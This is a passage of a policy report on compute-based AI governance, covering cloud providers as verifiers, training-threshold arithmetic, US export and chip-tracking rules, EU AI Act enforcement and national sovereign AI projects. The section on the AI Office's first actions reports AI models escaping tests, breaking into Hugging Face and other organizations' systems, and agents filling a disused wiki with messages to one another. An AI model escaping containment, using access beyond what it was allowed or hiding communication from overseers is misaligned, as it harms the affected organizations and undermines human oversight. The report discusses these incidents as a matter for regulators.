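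As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who rented which chips and for how long. It would normally keep these records private and share them with officials only if a law required regular reports, if it found a violation, or if officials made a lawful request.

A verifier does more than store records. It confirms who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, estimates how much compute the customer used, and works out whether the customer was training a model or serving users. Providers already hold much of the information they would need:

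| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Type of chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training |
| How busy each chip is | At some providers | The same, more precisely |
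| The customer's code and data | No, by design | What went into the model and which tests the customer ran |

Training can be recognized from outside because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, software sorted AI workloads into ten model types with 95% accuracy. They warn that conditions in such experiments were tidier than in a commercial data center. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

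Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A developer tells its cloud provider that it is training several small models, which need no notice. The provider compares this with the developer's usage, asks for an explanation if the two don't match, and refers the case to the regulator if the explanation is poor. This gives the regulator a source of information other than the developer. No single provider would see all the usage of a developer such as Anthropic, which rents from several companies, so the regulator would need records in a common format to add them up.

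As an enforcer, the provider could refuse to start a large run until the developer proved it had given notice. If a regulator told it to, it could also slow a customer's work, reduce the number of chips or close the account. Providers already close accounts, so this is the easiest part technically. But a provider can't block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it would have to see the code or data to tell the models apart. If a regulator had Microsoft close OpenAI's account, the hospital in Toronto could lose its service because of a model it had never used.

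### The arithmetic of a threshold

Almost all of these proposals exempt small users, and the usual way to define "small" is by the number of operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

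A cloud provider doesn't see the parameters or tokens, but it can approach the total from the other side. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and that achieves 40% of this in practice, because it spends time waiting for data. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

A 90-day training run would then need about 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and about 3,200 to reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

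The provider would not know that its customer achieved 40% efficiency. At perfect efficiency, about 13,000 chips could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the provider can ignore any customer who rented fewer than that, because they cannot have reached the threshold. A customer who rented 40,000 chips could easily have reached it, but may instead have trained a dozen smaller models or served millions of users. Rental records set an upper limit on the size of a run, and the provider needs the other information in the table to find out what the customer did.

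The American export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold by how much computing power a customer can use, equivalent to about 750 H100s, rather than by how many operations the customer has performed. That capacity is known from the first day of the contract, whereas a training run is known to pass an operations threshold only after weeks of work, unless the developer has to announce its plans in advance.

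### What is in force and what governments dropped

The United States came closest to this scheme with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large clusters and share safety test results. Cloud companies were to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

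The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud companies in January 2024. Companies would have had to report a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, among other details about the customer's run, according to Lu (2025) in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. American providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to operate customer identification programs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Lu still described the rule as a draft in the fall of 2025.

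Some customer checks have since become law through export controls. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The November rule has a similar effect in other countries, because its license requirement gives exporters and data centers good reason to find out who owns each large customer. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers a data center that begins serving a large Chinese-owned customer after the chips arrive. It does not make data centers check whether a customer's model is safe.

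Congress has meanwhile been considering whether chips should report their location. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The requirement would take effect within a year of the law's passage, according to the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, company statements and signals from the chip. In November, negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defense bill.

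The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. In *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining signals with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

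The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET's more independent assessment also suggests that the requirements are feasible, though a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

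The main proposals and rules now stand as follows:

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Developers notify the US government before frontier training runs | In force from October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Proposed January 2024; still a draft in fall 2025 |
| Recipients of some chips in China screen remote users | Rule of January 2026 |
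| Exporters need a license for chips in data centers with large Chinese-owned customers | In force since November 2026 |
| Exported chips allow checks on their location | Before Congress in November 2026 |
| Safety duties for developers above a training threshold | In EU law (10^25) and California law (10^26); California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 |
| Export licenses for the weights of closed models above 10^26 operations | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |

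None of these measures requires cloud companies to report an American developer's training run to a public body, which Heim and colleagues wanted the United States to require next. The threshold laws use compute only to decide which developers have duties, and the developers count their own computing operations. Governments have so far more readily adopted the parts of the scheme that keep chips from a rival than the parts that would let them oversee their own companies.

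### Privacy and the limits of looking inside

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy and have built technology to provide it. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep their own encryption keys. They can also use confidential computing, in which the chip processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud company's staff can't read. A government that wanted to know what a model was learning would have to make the provider break or avoid these protections.

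Lu argues that this could violate the US Constitution in two ways. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches. A cloud company may count as the government's agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers, and customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu considers code a form of speech, so an order to write a decryption tool would compel the company to say something it disagrees with.

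The second argument is probably weaker. American law has long required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with a warrant, and much of that equipment runs on code. The first argument is a serious problem for some versions of compute oversight, including the 2024 draft, which asked cloud companies to report foreign customers' models that could assist cyberattacks but didn't explain how to identify them. The companies probably could not have done so without examining the model or its data.

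Lu objects much less to reports of how much compute a customer used and for how long. American courts give weaker protection to information that people give a company in the ordinary course of business. Heim and colleagues mostly limit their proposals to this kind of information and would apply them only to the few companies able to train frontier models. The two sides nearly agree on this narrower scheme.

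But regulators would also learn less under the narrower scheme. They would know that a company had probably performed 10^26 operations, but little about what the resulting model could do. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a developer prove that it used certain data or ran a certain safety test without revealing anything else, though they say this still needs research.

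Foreign customers have more reason to worry about surveillance. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States, and the 2024 draft applied only to foreign customers. A Canadian developer that rents American compute would have to rely on Canadian law, the provider's promises and its own encryption.

### How well compute tracks danger

The number of operations measures how much compute went into a model, not what the model learned. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialized models could be dangerous even if trained with little compute. The rule of thumb also leaves out post-training, which can make a model much more capable, and the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer distilled.

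Sastry and colleagues reply that compute is still a good rough guide for general-purpose models. By the time they wrote, the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months since 2010, and a model's prediction errors tend to fall smoothly as training compute rises. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest models. They also admit that particular abilities can emerge suddenly, so a regulator can't calculate from the number of training operations whether a model will be able to write a working cyberattack.

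This reply is convincing if the threshold only determines which models officials should examine first, since a false alarm then means just some paperwork and testing for the developer. It is much less convincing if it determines which models are legal, because a harmless large model would be banned while a dangerous small one would not. Biden's order partly addressed this problem by setting separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such rules can cover smaller models, but officials have to know in advance which kinds of data to worry about.

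### Cloud companies with interests of their own

Cloud companies often compete with the customers they might report as suspicious, which banks seldom do. *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy program at Vanderbilt University, describes the largest cloud companies as supplying, buying from, competing with and investing in the companies that rent from them. Amazon had several of these relationships with Anthropic when it relayed the warning that led to the June order against Anthropic.

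The conflict is worse when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models on its own chips, so under this scheme one part of Google would verify another and, if necessary, cut it off. Heim and colleagues insist that internal use must count like any other. That would bring it under the rules, but Google would still be checking itself. A regulator could inspect such companies directly or appoint an outside auditor, though it would then need more technical staff of its own.

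The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator would go further and regulate cloud companies like utilities. Its proposals include structural separation, which would bar a cloud company from also running businesses that compete with its customers, and a duty to treat customers neutrally. It also supports customer identity checks. Separation would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would mean breaking up some of the world's largest companies, which is far harder than adding a reporting duty.

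### Who would gain from the oversight

Sastry and colleagues list the centralization of power among the main risks of their proposal. If officials can see who is training a model and stop them, a government could use that power to favor its friends or silence its critics. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards, regular reviews of what the rules cover, and an exemption for small-scale computing.

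The exemption addresses the common fear that the rules would crush small competitors. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, renting 32,000 of them for 90 days costs about $140 million. A company that can pay this can probably afford to file a report, though a demanding license would still be easier for Google to obtain than for a start-up.

The concentration of power among countries is harder to fix. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the records and the ability to cut off customers would be mostly under American control. A regulator in Brazil would learn about a training run in Texas only if the company or the US government chose to share that information. Heim and colleagues recognize that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that foreign governments may buy less from American cloud companies that report to the US government. They left the international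 arrangements largely to later research.

Supporters can fairly answer that companies already have the power to cut off customers. Microsoft used it against the Israeli defense ministry under its own terms of service, with no public body involved. A law could at least require companies to give reasons and allow an appeal. An international chip register or multiparty control would also give other countries some say. But those remain proposals, while the compute controls in force are mainly export rules that one government wrote for its own security.

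Other governments could demand the same records from data centers on their own territory, whoever owns the chips. That would help a country such as Sweden, which hosts large AI data centers, but not the many countries that have none.

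## The view that large markets can regulate without owning the inputs

A government without data centers can still decide who may sell to its people. If its market is rich enough, foreign companies will accept many rules to stay in it. Supporters of the fourth view think this is enough to govern advanced AI. Their main example is the European Union, which has about 450 million people but only one well-known developer of large models, the French company Mistral.

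### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and expanded on it in a 2020 book of that name. She observed that companies often follow EU rules worldwide, even where no law requires it, because following one strict standard everywhere is cheaper than following several. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers in every country. Other legislatures may then copy the rule. Companies that already follow it have little reason to object, since a local law would put the same costs on their competitors.

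Bradford sets five conditions. The market must be large, and the regulator must have the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which investors can take elsewhere. Finally, the company must find it impractical or expensive to make a separate version for the strict market.

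The EU has a large market, and its AI Act of 2024 is stricter than any American federal law on AI. The amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. European users can't move to escape the law, but developers can train and test their models elsewhere. It is less clear how well the EU can enforce the Act and how much it would cost developers to make separate versions for Europe.

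### What the Act requires, and what a company could limit to Europe

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market the model's provider. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) by the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

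The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, secure it against attackers, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

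Some of these duties are much harder than others to confine to one continent. A developer won't train a second large model for Europe unless it has to. Filters and labels are software settings that it can change according to where the user is:

| Duty | Could a developer comply for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Respect European copyright rules when collecting training data | Hardly, without training a second model |
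| Publish a summary of the training data | No, since anyone can read it |
| Test the model for large-scale risks | No, if the same model is on sale everywhere |
| Add safeguards against those risks | Partly, since filters can differ by country |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, since the report goes to European authorities |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Yes, by the user's location |

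The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for duties about how a company builds and tests a model, and weakest for duties about how it runs the service. The hospital in Toronto would benefit from the tests of GPT-5 that European rules require but not receive the incident reports.

A company can also withhold a product from the EU. In 2024 Meta refused to give companies and individuals based in the EU a license for its Llama models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But leaving the EU market is expensive for a company with many European customers. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

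Delaying a launch is more tempting. A leading model may have a successor within months, so a developer that launches in Europe six weeks late loses some revenue, while European businesses spend those weeks with weaker tools than their competitors. Whether the developer or Europe gives way depends on which loses more, as in Hirschman's account of trade.

The EU had the least leverage over Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic was not selling the model to the public, so the EU could not threaten to close its market, and European officials wanted access for their own security. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to share the model in June 2026 after months of EU requests. OpenAI had offered the EU access on its own initiative during the talks with Anthropic, KFGO reported.

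### The code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

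Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Joel Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Commission has warned in its guidelines that companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information.

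Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that leading developers had expressed interest in using the code as a worldwide baseline, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would be a Brussels effect, but developers also influenced the EU. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and the code's safety chapter asks for a similar document. A developer that now applies such a framework everywhere might have done so without the EU, though the Act, like California's SB 53, adds public enforcement.

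### The powers since August 2, 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office, which does most of this work, can now demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then require the provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. Christoph compares this feature with EU competition law.

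The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives officials a broad right to examine models. They can ask for the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for every level of access the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider turn off logs that would show it what the evaluators are doing.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can issue an emergency order to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. Such an order would bind Anthropic only within the EU, whereas Lutnick's letter of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from users worldwide without citing a breach of a safety rule.

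The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU could be fined 15% of its annual EU revenue. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to give information or blocking an evaluation, even if the model itself is safe. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

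The companies' home state can retaliate. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, The Next Web reported. If a fine on an AI company led to such tariffs, European exporters would bear part of the burden. This risk may make the Commission more cautious than its legal powers suggest.

### The people who have to use them

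Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament in spring 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A few months later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the safety unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two during 2027.

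If it fills all of these posts, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that they need at least 200. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither figure comes from a measured workload, but both are well above the Commission's plans. The office has also taken on more work this year, including AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines.

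Low pay explains only part of the shortage. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission also hires only EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not enforce a law, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

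A scientific panel of 60 independent experts gives the office some of the knowledge it lacks. Members don't have to be EU citizens, though the European Commission allows at most three from any country. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk and advise on how to evaluate a model. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, so they can't replace staff who read companies' documents every day.

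Even a small office may be able to use its powers to demand information well, because the provider has to do most of the work. Evaluating a frontier model or defending a large fine in court would take far more of the office's own time.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. The office asked how the companies protect their models, let outsiders test them and monitor their use after release. It separately approached providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

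The requests followed a summer in which AI models repeatedly escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

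On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by December 6, four months after its powers began, the Commission had used only the mildest of them, requests for information, against the two companies. This is not especially slow for the Commission. In the first year of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, it opened several cases but imposed no fines.

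The record on incident reports is more worrying. The code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. The duty already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

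In another case, OpenAI's agents had filled a disused German wiki with messages to one another. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI may not have been required to report this, since the code's categories depend mostly on harm and the wiki had no active users. Regulators may still want to know about such behavior because it could come before something worse.

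The AI Office no longer depends entirely on developers to tell it about problems. It has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on someone else's model, so an employee who knows about an unreported escape can now send it the evidence.

### Does the Act cover testing and internal use?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out a legal problem with the two cases. The Act exempts the "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act has no clear rule for a model that escapes a closed test (MLex, 2026).

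Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat a model's escape as putting it into service. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The break-in affected European customers of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

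Under the official's reading, the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, so the AI Office could punish poor containment afterward but couldn't require better containment beforehand. The Commission may have a better argument in the OpenAI case. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a series that OpenAI released widely on July 9. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time of the break-in, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the exemption would be much harder to invoke for it.

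A broader objection to governing AI through markets lies behind this dispute. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Developers make many of the most important decisions earlier, and a model can do harm inside the company before anyone buys it.

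The Commission replies that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until its retirement. This answers the objection for a model that the company eventually sells in Europe, because the provider must then account for how it trained and tested it, but it does not obviously help with a model that never reaches the European market. The Act's preamble also excludes models used only for internal processes, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A company and the Commission could disagree for years about whether a model that helps to build the next product is essential to it.

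A developer that keeps its strongest model in its American offices is therefore largely beyond the EU's reach, unless something goes wrong in Europe. The EU still has indirect leverage because the company usually wants to sell other models there. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can respond to a restriction by shutting down the restricted model and using another. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the code, and perhaps restricting a model's internet access until they have fixed its safety problems. Restricting internet access would be more useful against escapes than banning sales, though it would probably raise the same dispute about testing.

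### Smaller markets

Other governments without leading developers have tried less demanding rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as an eighth case. It scores each government's official policies on criteria such as how much of the AI life cycle they cover, and ties each score to a particular provision. The scores measure written policies, not whether companies comply with them. The framework deliberately gives no credit for a large economy, so two countries with identical policies and institutions would score the same even if a developer could easily do without customers in only one of them.

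Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. If a foreign developer ignores a request, the government can embarrass it by disclosing this publicly, which may work well on a company that wants Japanese corporate customers. Singapore mostly issues nonbinding guidance, including a framework for AI agents in January 2026. With about six million people, Singapore would have trouble forcing a global company to change a model, but companies may adopt its guidance if they find it useful.

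South Korea has gone further, with a comprehensive AI law that took effect in January 2026. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, much as they must in the EU. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. By comparison, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under the EU's AI Act.

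## The view that dependent countries must build or pool their own capacity

A regulator that can keep a model off its market still can't make a foreign company keep supplying one. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, the EU's AI Act gave European users no way to get it back. People who hold this view conclude that countries without leading developers need some chips, models or data that they own or share with other countries. Governments usually call this sovereign AI.

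### What governments want from it

The June order made continuity of service a pressing reason for countries to build or pool their own capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

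Governments also have secrets to protect. A ministry that sends documents to a model in another country has to trust both the company running it and that country's laws. If the model runs on the ministry's own machines, national courts and auditors can at least obtain the records.

Language and culture are a third motive. Singapore's government developed the SEA-LION models, which reportedly handle Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models do. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), South Korea's push for its own models came partly from OpenAI's GPT-4 describing the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan. The Korean government rejects that description, but Japan does claim the islands, so this example is more about whose account of the facts a model gives than about how well it handles Korean. A national model can promote its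 government's position as well as meet its citizens' needs.

Officials disagree about how much control is enough. Britain's AI minister speaks of the state having "strategic leverage" to secure access to AI. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defines AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms. No country has that, not even the United States, which relies on ASML and TSMC. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that nearly every state can only choose among forms of "managed dependency", by selecting its suppliers, spreading its risks and negotiating terms.

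A country can control infrastructure, models, data or the running of models without controlling the others, so it helps to consider each separately. Ontario could own a data center that an American company operates. It could download a model's weights but have to rent the machines to run them, or hold millions of patient records but have no means of training a model on them. Public debate tends to neglect control over the running of models, which includes who has administrator access, who installs updates and who can shut the service down. If a foreign supplier cut off the hospital in Toronto, this kind of control would matter most.

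### What countries are building

The best count of sovereign AI projects comes from CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs a formal government commitment, such as a law or contract, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time. It must treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset and put resources into AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The chips must be in the country or its region, though a foreign company may operate them. Buying ordinary access to a commercial model does not count.

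By mid-2026, 184 projects in 67 countries met these tests, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 41 of them in the first half of the year. Of those, 80% involved infrastructure, compared with 62% of projects started in the previous six months and 59% of all 184. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project.

In a count of projects, a cluster that cost a government $2 million counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion AI cloud. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money governments have disclosed, and those totals mix announced plans with actual spending. The index also leaves out regulators, testing staff and legal powers, which may be the cheapest ways for a small country to gain some control.

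Most of the model projects that disclose a base started from a foreign open-weight model and trained it further on local material. Meta's Llama is the most common base, and three-fifths of the foreign bases are American. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. CNAS says countries train about 40% of model projects from scratch, but its own project list has 21 out of about 63, or a third. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

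A small model can still be good enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and it performs far below frontier models. The Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version translates them better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models. Translation is a narrow task with plenty of past examples to learn from, and the canton would hesitate to send these documents abroad. However, Llama Scout is not one of the strongest models, so Ticino may have given up some quality by not using a stronger one.

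### One national model, layer by layer

South Korea's A.X K1 is among the most ambitious of these projects. A consortium led by SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, trained it from scratch with government funding and released it in December 2025. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about

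6 × 33 × 10^9 × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

That is 2% of California's threshold for frontier developers, and less than 0.25% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. SK Telecom needed at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips and about 73 days.

| Layer | Who controls it | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | SK Telecom, which bought its own | Design and manufacture, so replacements depend on American export rules |
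| Training data | The consortium | Foreign owners of websites can block later collection |
| Weights | The consortium, and anyone with a copy | An American platform, Hugging Face, hosts the public copy, but the consortium can keep its own |
| Running the model | Anyone with enough chips | The supply of new chips and much of the software that drives them |

Korea's position is strong for the model it already has. At one byte per parameter, A.X K1 takes up 519 gigabytes, which just fits in the memory of four H200s. If the United States stopped all chip sales, SK Telecom could keep running the model until its machines wore out. But it would struggle to train a much larger successor unless Korean chips improved quickly. Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips, belongs to the consortium.

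CNAS's entry for A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, although the index's rules count the maker of a project's main hardware as a partner. Between April and August 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. If other entries have the same gap, the share overstates how independent the projects are. CNAS finds Nvidia's chips in 45% of all infrastructure projects, and says that building a national data center to escape American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer.

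The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud leaves much more under foreign control. It has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The emirate's government sponsors it and keeps sensitive data within the emirate's borders, but Oracle, an American company, operates it. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could therefore interrupt the service, whereas no American company runs A.X K1. CNAS counts both as sovereign AI projects.

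### The layers within reach

Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries with little AI capacity not to try to train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws about as much power as a small city. The cost of the largest training runs has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that caught up once would soon fall behind again. They think four other forms of control are affordable, with costs that are only orders of magnitude:

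| Form of control | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and law | Authority over national data, and the power to audit AI systems in use | Modest, mostly for legal work and institutions |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
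| Testing and skills | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Woodward and Rogoyski would make these part of a layered strategy. A government would also negotiate with the producing states for continued access, share computing power with its neighbors and maintain ordinary cybersecurity, which they think protects a poor country better today than money spent on training. Organizations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that its weights should be stored on local disks, because a government could close a download site as easily as an API. They also want operators to practice switching regularly. If a supplier then disappeared, the service would get worse but would not stop.

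The fallback still needs chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. At $10 per chip per hour, a recent market price for one of Nvidia's newer chips, 64 chips would cost about $5.6 million a year. Most governments could afford that, though a single installation could serve only a small part of a country's demand. A separate question is how close open-weight models will stay to the best closed ones.

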